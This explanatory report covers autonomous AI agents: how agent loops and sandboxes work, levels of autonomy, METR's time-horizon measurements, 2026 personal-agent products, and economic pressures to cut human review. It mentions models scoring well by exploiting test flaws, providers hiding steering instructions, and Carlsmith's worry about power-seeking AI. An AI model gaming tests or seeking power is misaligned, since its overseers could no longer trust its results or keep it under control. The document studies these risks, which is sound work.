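# Autonomous AI agents, the profit in controlling them, and how control can be lost

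## What makes an AI agent different from a chatbot?

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through other software. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. A chatbot uses such a model to answer messages and leaves every action to the user. If a customer wants a refund, a chatbot explains how to claim it, while an agent can log in to the shop's website, fill in the claim and send it.

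Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That study of how people use Anthropic's Claude models counted any AI system as an agent if it had tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's older textbook definition is much broader and covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) limits the term to software systems that contain at least one AI model and act within some environment, such as a web browser or a computer's files.

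*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes the change for consumers as a move from using tools to "delegating outcomes". The way harm occurs also changes. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent systems, chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, for example by running malicious code that the chatbot wrote. An agent can cause harm directly, for example by breaking into a website.

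### The agent loop

The model inside an agent still only produces text. The acting falls to the scaffold, the software around the model, which many engineers call a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the cycle from the inside, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex:

1. The user types a goal. The scaffold places it in a longer text, the prompt, together with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of what the agent may touch.
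2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, meaning a request to run something outside the model, such as a search or a command.
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold runs it.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The longer prompt goes back to the model, whose next output can take the result into account.
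6. The loop stops when the model returns a message and no further tool call. That message may report a finished job or put a question to the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls this way. Each call lengthens the prompt, and every model has a maximum length of text it can process, so Codex condenses the history once it passes a threshold. The model may then receive only a shortened version of what the user typed an hour earlier.

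Some limits on an agent enter this loop as instructions in the prompt, such as when to ask the user's permission. Others are barriers in the software, such as a sandbox that restricts which files and networks a command can reach. A model can produce output that disregards an instruction, but a software barrier holds whatever the model produces, unless the barrier has a gap. Gaps are easy to leave, and Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

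### A cheaper electricity contract

A person in Britain might type, "Find me a cheaper electricity contract." The CMA lists switching providers and understanding tariffs among the tiring consumer chores that agents might take over.

A chatbot gives advice on switching energy supplier. It would probably ask for the person's current supplier and tariff, energy use, payment method and postcode, which are the details listed in Energy Saving Trust's *Switching your energy supplier*, a guide for British households. It might also warn about exit fees and suggest some comparison websites. If the person copies in the figures from a bill, the chatbot can do the arithmetic. The person has to make any switch themselves.

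An agent with a web browser, access to the person's email and their saved bank details could carry the job through:

| Step | Private data it reads or shares | Does it commit the person? | What it could ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the current supplier's account and reads the tariff, end date and past usage | Password, address, usage | No | May I use this login? |
| Checks whether leaving now would cost an exit fee | Contract terms | No | Pay the fee, or wait? |
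| Enters the details on a comparison site | Postcode and usage, now with a third party | No | May I share these? |
| Ranks the offers and picks one | Nothing new | No, though it settles a matter of taste | Lowest price, fixed term or better service? |
| Submits the new supplier's form | Name, address, bank details | Yes, to a contract and its payments | Shall I sign? |
| Reads and files the confirmation email | The inbox | It lets the time for cancelling run | Do you still want this deal? |
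| Sends a closing message and stops | Nothing new | No | |

According to Citizens Advice's *Switch energy supplier or tariff*, a customer on a fixed tariff may have to pay an exit fee if they switch with 50 days or more left on the contract. An agent that compared only unit prices could pick a tariff with a lower unit price and leave the customer worse off.

Submitting the form commits the customer to the new deal. Fife Council's *Switching suppliers* explains that British customers can cancel a new gas or electricity deal within 14 days without giving a reason, but to do so they must know that they have signed up. If the same agent also handles their inbox, they may never see the new supplier's confirmation.

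### Capability, autonomy and initiative

Discussions of agents often confuse three properties that vary independently. Capability is the range of tasks a system can complete. Autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving the work. Initiative is whether it starts work without a new request, triggered by a schedule or an event.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. With the same model, tools and computer, a developer can build an agent that stops for the user before each action or one that never stops. Even a program that can use only a calculator, and so has very little capability, can be highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Some usage data also suggests that autonomy depends on more than capability. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of work by its coding agent lengthened smoothly across model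 releases, whereas they should have jumped at each launch if capability were the only cause. The company attributes the increase partly to growing trust among heavy users and improvements to the product, and it acknowledges that the length of a stretch is an imperfect measure of autonomy.

Initiative is different from autonomy, though the two are easily confused. An electricity agent that checks prices every Monday and sends its owner a note has initiative but almost no autonomy, because it leaves every important step to the owner. An agent that waits for a request and then signs a contract without being told to has autonomy but little initiative. The CMA foresees agents with both, with the search for better deals becoming "an ongoing background process". A person could then change electricity supplier without thinking about it.

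### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues set out five levels to make the design decision explicit, and named each after the role left to the user. The last column applies their scheme to the electricity contract.

| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do | The electricity contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Command or approve every action | The person runs the search; the agent explains a tariff |
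| L2, collaborator | Both plan and divide the work | Edit the plan and the results, or take over at any time | The agent gathers offers while the person checks the exit fee |
| L3, consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's views | Comment, request changes, pause | The agent asks whether price or a fixed term matters more |
| L4, approver | The agent does everything except steps that need clearance | Approve or refuse; set in advance what needs approval | The agent picks a contract and asks for a yes |
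| L5, observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity log; use an emergency off switch | The person finds the new contract in the log |

Between L2 and L3, the user may lose the ability to take over the work and be left to send requests. Between L3 and L4, the user goes from being a consultant who hears the options to an approver who sees one option the agent has already chosen. Feng and colleagues worry that approval at L4 can become rubber-stamping, and they leave open how an agent would reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

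As of June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2 and the coding agent Devin at L4. These products change quickly, so the placements are best read as illustrations.

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are another scale of this kind. The same label can describe the AI's role on one scale and the user's on another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, reproduces a scale on which the AI is the "consultant", active only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads.

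Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 scale the compendium also covers, suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues reply that a highly capable agent can be useful at any level. Both can be right, since capability may limit how much autonomy is sensible without determining how much a company grants. But capability and autonomy are harder to separate when measuring an agent. Feng and colleagues propose testing it first with no human help, then with increasing amounts until it passes a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. A better model would need less help and so would score as more autonomous, even if nobody had changed how often it was built to ask for help.

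Sources disagree on whether L5 agents exist. *Defining AI Agents*, citing work from 2025, holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But Feng and colleagues list Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research, as L5 agents. They think L5 is easiest to justify in a closed environment, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

### What makes a system more of an agent

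The five levels describe the user's position. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, looked at the system itself, and declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They identified four characteristics that raise a system's degree of agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
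- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the references and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does these steps itself, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include. The electricity request also requires a choice, by a person or the system, because "cheaper" could mean the lowest bill next month or the lowest total cost over two years, including the exit fee.

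In this scheme, autonomy is closest to directness of impact, which is why Chan and colleagues distinguish it from agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, yet they affect only the product in front of them, so they count as autonomous but not as agents.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agent" to counter a common view that developers fully control what their systems do. A system that works out its own route to a goal can take one its developers did not foresee, even when the code contains no mistake. To the objection that the word excuses developers from responsibility, they answer that delegating a task does not remove responsibility for it. They cite employment law, under which an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

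### Control, and who holds it

Control over an agent is the practical ability to set its goals, see what it does, correct it, stop it and do without it. A person can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. The person who wanted cheaper electricity may have set the goal but be unable to find out why the agent passed over a particular supplier. They also have to correct the agent before it submits the form, because stopping it afterwards does not cancel the contract. The DRCF's *The future of agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of UK regulators, describes a customer who struggles to contest an agent's refusal of a refund.

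People most easily overlook the need to be able to do without the agent. Being able to switch it off is of little use to a household or firm that can no longer manage the work itself. The CMA warns that consumers may find it hard to move their data, preferences or an agent's stored "memory" to a rival, and that long reliance may leave them less able to notice errors.

It also matters whose control is at issue. A user has control when she tells the electricity agent to sign nothing without her approval and the scaffold enforces that instruction.

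The provider, the company that supplies and operates the agent, has a different kind of control. Bolin explains that each part of a Codex prompt has a rank, and the highest-ranking text, which comes from OpenAI's server, takes priority over whatever the user types. Providers have good reasons to rank prompts this way, such as enforcing safety rules. But the provider of a shopping agent could also use the highest-ranking text to favour certain electricity suppliers, and the customer might never see the instruction. *The AI Agent Index* raises the broader possibility that large platform companies could use their agents to gain influence over users and the businesses those agents deal with.

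Society's control is the public's ability, through law, regulators and elected government, to decide what agents may do and to change those decisions. UK consumer law, for example, applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision. The public could lose control of the overall result even if every company controls its own agent. The CMA gives the example of several sellers using agents that react to one another's prices. Competition may weaken and customers may pay more, even if the sellers never communicate.

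## How did chatbots become agents, and how much can agents now do alone?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a chatbot with no tools. Over the next four years, developers turned chatbots into agents by building more software around the model and training the model differently.

### Tools and the first loops

The first step was to give chatbots tools. In March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins that let it look up flights or fill a grocery basket through other companies' services. The model could now use information that was not in its training data, and its output could change something outside the conversation.

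Many tasks need more than one tool call, because the second step depends on the result of the first. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate between short written reasoning and actions. With the electricity contract, the model might write that an exit fee could apply, look up the contract, read the fee and then reconsider which offer is cheapest. Models that only reasoned tended to invent facts and build on them, and models that only acted tended to lose track of the goal. With only one or two worked examples in its prompt, the method succeeded more often than systems trained by imitation or by trial and error, by 34 percentage points in a text simulation of household chores and by 10 in a simulated online shop.

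AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop of this kind. The user typed a goal, and the model split it into subtasks, worked on them with web searches and files, and chose what to do next. The program attracted a lot of attention but seldom finished anything substantial. It often repeated steps or wandered away from the goal. It failed partly because errors add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, will finish a twenty-step job only about 36% of the time.

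### Training on long tasks

The basic loop has changed little since AutoGPT, but the models inside it have become much better at completing tasks. One cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The training then makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. In a long task, that behaviour can include noticing that a command has failed and trying another.

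Programming suits this method because software can check the answer by running the code. Coding agents were therefore among the first to do long jobs well. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in May with Codex, which used a model trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed the models' progress on longer tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

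The same training is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review). An agent's skill at writing code is therefore weak evidence of its skill at tasks such as settling a dispute between two colleagues.

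### Screens, memory and schedules

Early agents could use only services that software could connect to directly. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer through its screen. The model receives a screenshot and returns a mouse movement or keystrokes, which the scaffold carries out. OpenAI's Operator applied the same idea to a web browser in January 2025. These agents could use websites built for people, though clumsily at first. According to iTnews' *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers*, Anthropic's September 2025 model scored about 60% on a test of operating a computer, up from roughly 40% for earlier models.

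Memory let an agent carry work and preferences from one session to the next. The scaffold saves notes and puts the relevant ones into later prompts, while the model itself does not learn from each conversation. A user who mentions a friend's food allergy once does not have to repeat it, and the provider builds up a record of the user's life.

Schedules and triggers, such as a timer or an incoming email, let agents start work without a user prompting them. Developers also let agents direct other agents. A lead agent divides a job and gives each part to another agent with its own prompt, so the agents can work in parallel and no single prompt grows too long. But those agents receive the user's request through the lead agent, so if it leaves out one of the user's conditions, the agent doing the work may never see it.

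### The personal agents of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 several companies were selling or giving away products that combined all of these additions. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes OpenAI's version as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time, and compares them to Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf", according to Meta's announcement (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse also keeps working after the user closes the app and makes unrequested suggestions, such as a shopping list based on a saved recipe video, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent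 That Can Handle Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which run on its GPT-6 Astra model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and connects to more than 4,000 apps, according to ASCII's *OpenAI、24時間働くAIエージェント「dots」発表 ただしプロ向け、月額500ドルの新プランも* (2026). A dot also directs other agents, opening separate chats to do the work and then reporting back, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an automated summary of a technology newsletter. OpenAI aimed dots at work and at paying customers. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* puts the cheapest Pro subscription at $100 a month.

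Anthropic announced Claude Duet, a personal AI agent for professionals and small businesses, on 21 October, initially as a preview with a waiting list. Google has a rival, Gemini Spark, which it describes as "your 24/7 personal AI agent", according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*.

The companies' descriptions of Muse, dots and Duet put the limits in similar places:

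| Agent | What it may do unprompted | When it must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Continue towards a goal with the app closed; make suggestions from what it remembers | Before it sends an email or buys something |
| Dots | Review what arrived overnight and report the important items in the morning | Before important actions and financial transactions |
| Claude Duet | Prepare a daily briefing, check connected accounts every few hours, draft replies | Before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything |

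The rule for dots, which comes from 24 Kanal's *OpenAI запустила постійно активних агентів під назвою Dots* (2026), depends heavily on what counts as "important". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tested a dot that declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. Some people would consider that trivial, but others would want to decide for themselves whether to move the other appointment.

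Anthropic's list for Duet is more specific and prohibits some actions outright. The Indian Express reports that Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. For actions the list doesn't cover, a separate program called a classifier decides whether Duet can go ahead. Meta similarly uses a second system, Sentinel, to check whatever Muse tries to do online and determine when to ask the user for permission.

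These accounts rest on what the companies said at launch. Anthropic's statement that Duet "is designed to ask" describes the intended behavior but doesn't include a failure rate. The company also acknowledged that Duet can misjudge urgency and is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

### How METR measures what agents can do alone

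METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an agent can do without help. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR gives the model a scaffold with tools and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test.

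METR next fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), a formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions. At 80% this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one.

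Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how large the gap can be. METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete roughly 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks, so its success rate declines gradually, with no sharp limit at five hours.

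Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for an agent that pays bills without supervision. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, though people often confuse it with how long an agent can keep running. An Anthropic executive said that one customer had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code autonomously for 30 hours, iTnews reported, but METR estimated the same model's 50% horizon at about two hours. An agent can spend all day on a job that would take a person a morning, or on many small changes that are each easy. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

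### From minutes to more than a working day

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. These are some of its results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
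| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. This change is small compared with the width of the intervals, and even smaller compared with the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

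In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, too few remain to tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60. In February 2026, a METR progress report had already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

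Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the starting date. In the January data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, and before METR changed its task set, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days.

Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of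 the early growth after GPT-4 look less impressive, but it does not account for the later growth, which took place among longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with length.

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

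### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations and have results that software can score. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knows the project. It therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent could do a professional's day of work. It has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software applies a test.

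OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

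In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such records that the time horizon is a badly misleading measure of real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's data give horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

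Part of that gap arises because the two figures measure different things. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows a project may finish a task in a tenth of the time that METR's outsiders need. That would shrink a gap of 33 or 41 times to about three or four. His comparison also uses projected horizons for the newest models, because METR's measurements had reached their ceiling. For Mythos Preview, the last model before that ceiling, he gives an 80% horizon of about four hours.

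Naam's objection is a persuasive warning against reading "16 hours" as two days of unsupervised office work, but a weaker reason to expect little change, because success on the longer tasks in OpenAI's records at least doubled in seven months. An agent that finishes about half of such tasks alone is also awkward to manage, since someone still has to find out which ones it finished.

### How autonomous the products are, and what their makers disclose

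A time horizon describes what a model can do in a test, and companies then decide how much of that ability their products can use. *The AI Agent Index* is the most systematic survey of those decisions up to the end of 2025. It records 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including its tools, its autonomy, the ways a user can intervene and its safety testing. The information comes from public documents and correspondence with the developers. The sample contains 12 chat products with agent features, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

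On the five-level scale from the previous section, the chat products were at L1 to L3, where the user stays involved during the work. The browser agents were at L4 or L5 and gave users little chance to step in during a task. On the business platforms, an employee makes most of the decisions while building an agent, at L1 or L2. The finished agent may then start when an email arrives and run at L3 to L5, so the employee may see almost nothing of its daily work.

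Developers disclosed much less about safety than about features. Thirteen of the agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

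These counts measure disclosure and may understate how much testing was done, because a company may have tested an agent and kept the results private. Some developers also publish safety results for the underlying model, but those results do not cover the tools, memory and permissions that a product adds. For example, a test might show that a model gives sound advice about electricity contracts without showing how often an agent built on it would sign one by mistake.

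The survey predates Muse, dots and Duet, which combine high autonomy with access to people's email and payments. When Anthropic opened Duet's waiting list, it promised to share information about the agent's safety soon, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026).

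## Why does it pay to give agents more autonomy?

Each time an agent stops to ask for approval, it saves its user less time, so households and firms have a reason to let agents do more unsupervised. The company that supplies an agent also gains from controlling it, but users would still have this reason to delegate even if they all owned their agents outright.

### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a tool, much like Google Maps. Tools and agents both work out which action would best serve some aim. A tool, such as a chatbot, then shows its answer to a person, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always leave out that last step, and that the result would be extremely useful and far safer.

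The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that people would not keep using tool AIs, because agents would be cheaper and more intelligent.

The cost argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If that part takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

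The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, so even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so removing them gives a greater speed-up. A firm might even choose an AI that is worse in other respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

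The overseer may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess suits the argument unusually well, because every game has a clear result and players could see when human help began to hurt. A firm has no equally clear way to tell whether its staff still improve an agent's letters to customers.

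Branwen argues that acting helps a system to learn and reason. An agent can choose what to examine, how long to work on a problem and what information to collect next. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games did not contain. Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which is a risky assumption when the agent has access to someone's bank account.

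Developments since 2016 only partly support Branwen. Language models gained most of their general knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything. But they became better at long tasks once developers gave them tools and trained them by trial and error.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, makes a related argument. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. For example, if a person asks a chatbot how to keep household bills low, it might reasonably recommend connecting an agent to their accounts.

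### Building planners despite the risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers why people would build AI systems that they had reason to fear. These systems would make and carry out plans, and would understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more money, computing power or influence. Carlsmith worries that such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, but he still expects people to have strong incentives to build them.

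Carlsmith's main reason is that planning is useful. Launching a product or running an experiment requires choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. Developers might also find that training one system to learn many tasks is cheaper than automating each task separately, and that the cheapest such system is a planner. Planning could even emerge in a system trained for something else. He compares the incentive to that of carpenters who make flammable tables because flammable wood is the cheapest material, even though customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

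Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that planners are uniquely useful. Translation and protein classification do not seem to need planning, and specialised systems may do many jobs better than general ones. People have also been poor at predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, many might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their situation, but the cars of the time managed with little. Carlsmith writes that he would take substantial comfort from evidence that planners were not uniquely useful.

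Companies already sell agents that pursue a goal over many steps, which answers part of this question. These products don't show whether the most profitable systems will need the broad understanding of power that worries him.

### Bounded services as an alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI without building general-purpose agents with open-ended goals. He described a large collection of AI services that each perform a limited task. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, and people could test, replace and supervise each one separately.

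Carlsmith explores the same idea using a chief executive's work as an example. One system could generate plans and another could forecast their effect on earnings. A third could predict whether a panel of people would consider each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. A person could do one of these jobs as a check on the rest. But the combined system still plans, even if no single part does, and Carlsmith expects pressure to replace the person as the other parts become faster.

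Drexler accepts that competition will favour direct AI control where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions are different because they are less urgent, the stakes are higher and people often disagree about what counts as success. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so very little is lost by letting a person choose among them. Drexler regards this oversight as part of the service's value, since a design is meant to give people what they want.

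He also points out that supervision can take less work per agent as the number of agents grows. If a thousand agents share what they learn, a person may need to explain an unfamiliar situation only once. Supervising a single agent that learned alone might be unbearably tedious.

Offering options works well for a few large decisions. A household can choose among three electricity tariffs in a minute. But much of the work firms want to delegate consists of hundreds of minor decisions a day, none of them urgent. Reviewing options for each one would use up the time the agent saved. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger against putting one general agent in charge of a company than against letting many limited agents do routine work without review.

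### How review limits output

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. With an agent, the person spends 10 minutes giving instructions and reviewing the result, or one minute if they almost stop reviewing.

| How the person works | Minutes of their time per task | Tasks in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 8 |
| With an agent, reviewing each result | 10 | 48 |
| With an agent, hardly reviewing | 1 | 480 |

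Adopting the agent adds 40 tasks a day, and giving up review adds another 432. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from giving up review, which doesn't require a better model.

The table leaves out the agents' speed because the example assumes that one person can run many agents at once, so the person's time limits output. If the agents became twice as fast, a careful reviewer would still finish 48 tasks. A better model raises output only if its work takes less time to explain or check, or if it leads the person to check less.

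A person could also review only some of the tasks. Someone who reviewed one task in ten would spend 19 minutes on every ten tasks and finish about 250 a day. If the errors were spread evenly, the reviewer would see only a tenth of them. Reviewers would do much better if they could tell in advance which tasks were risky, but that is also hard for the agents to judge.

The example also assumes that there are 480 tasks worth doing. A firm with only 48 could not sell more by dropping review, but it would spend less on wages because it would need 48 minutes of a person's time instead of eight hours.

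### When checking becomes the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around this limit. It assumes that human time is fixed and that two costs determine how firms use agents. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human attention and on how long the consequences take to appear.

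The two costs divide work into four zones. The economists defined and named the zones, but the examples are this report's.

| Zone | Can an agent do it cheaply? | Can people afford to check it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Converting a file to another format |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing thousands of long legal summaries |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Cutting hair |
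| Pure tacit | No | No | Judging which young scientist will do important work |

As automation becomes cheaper, more tasks move into the top two rows. If verification does not become cheaper at a similar rate, a growing share of them fall in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues call the distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". Total output can keep growing while the gap widens, but part of that output only looks useful because it meets the measured target without doing what people wanted.

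This would also explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first uses to spread. A user can usually tell within seconds whether an answer or a picture is good enough, but a project that takes an agent several days is much harder to judge.

The economists expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink just as demand for them rises. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of the people who could later check its agents. Experts also help AI systems replace them when they record what they know in a form the systems can learn from.

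The most questionable assumption is that verification must remain slow and depend on people. Software can often test code in seconds, and a firm could use a second AI system to review the first one's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, in which case the second adds confidence without catching the error. This risk varies by task. Arithmetic is easy to check independently, but a second model may accept a plausible legal argument for the same reasons the first wrote it. The prediction of a widening gap is therefore most convincing for work that has no reliable test and whose results take months or years to appear.

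### Competition and the cost of errors

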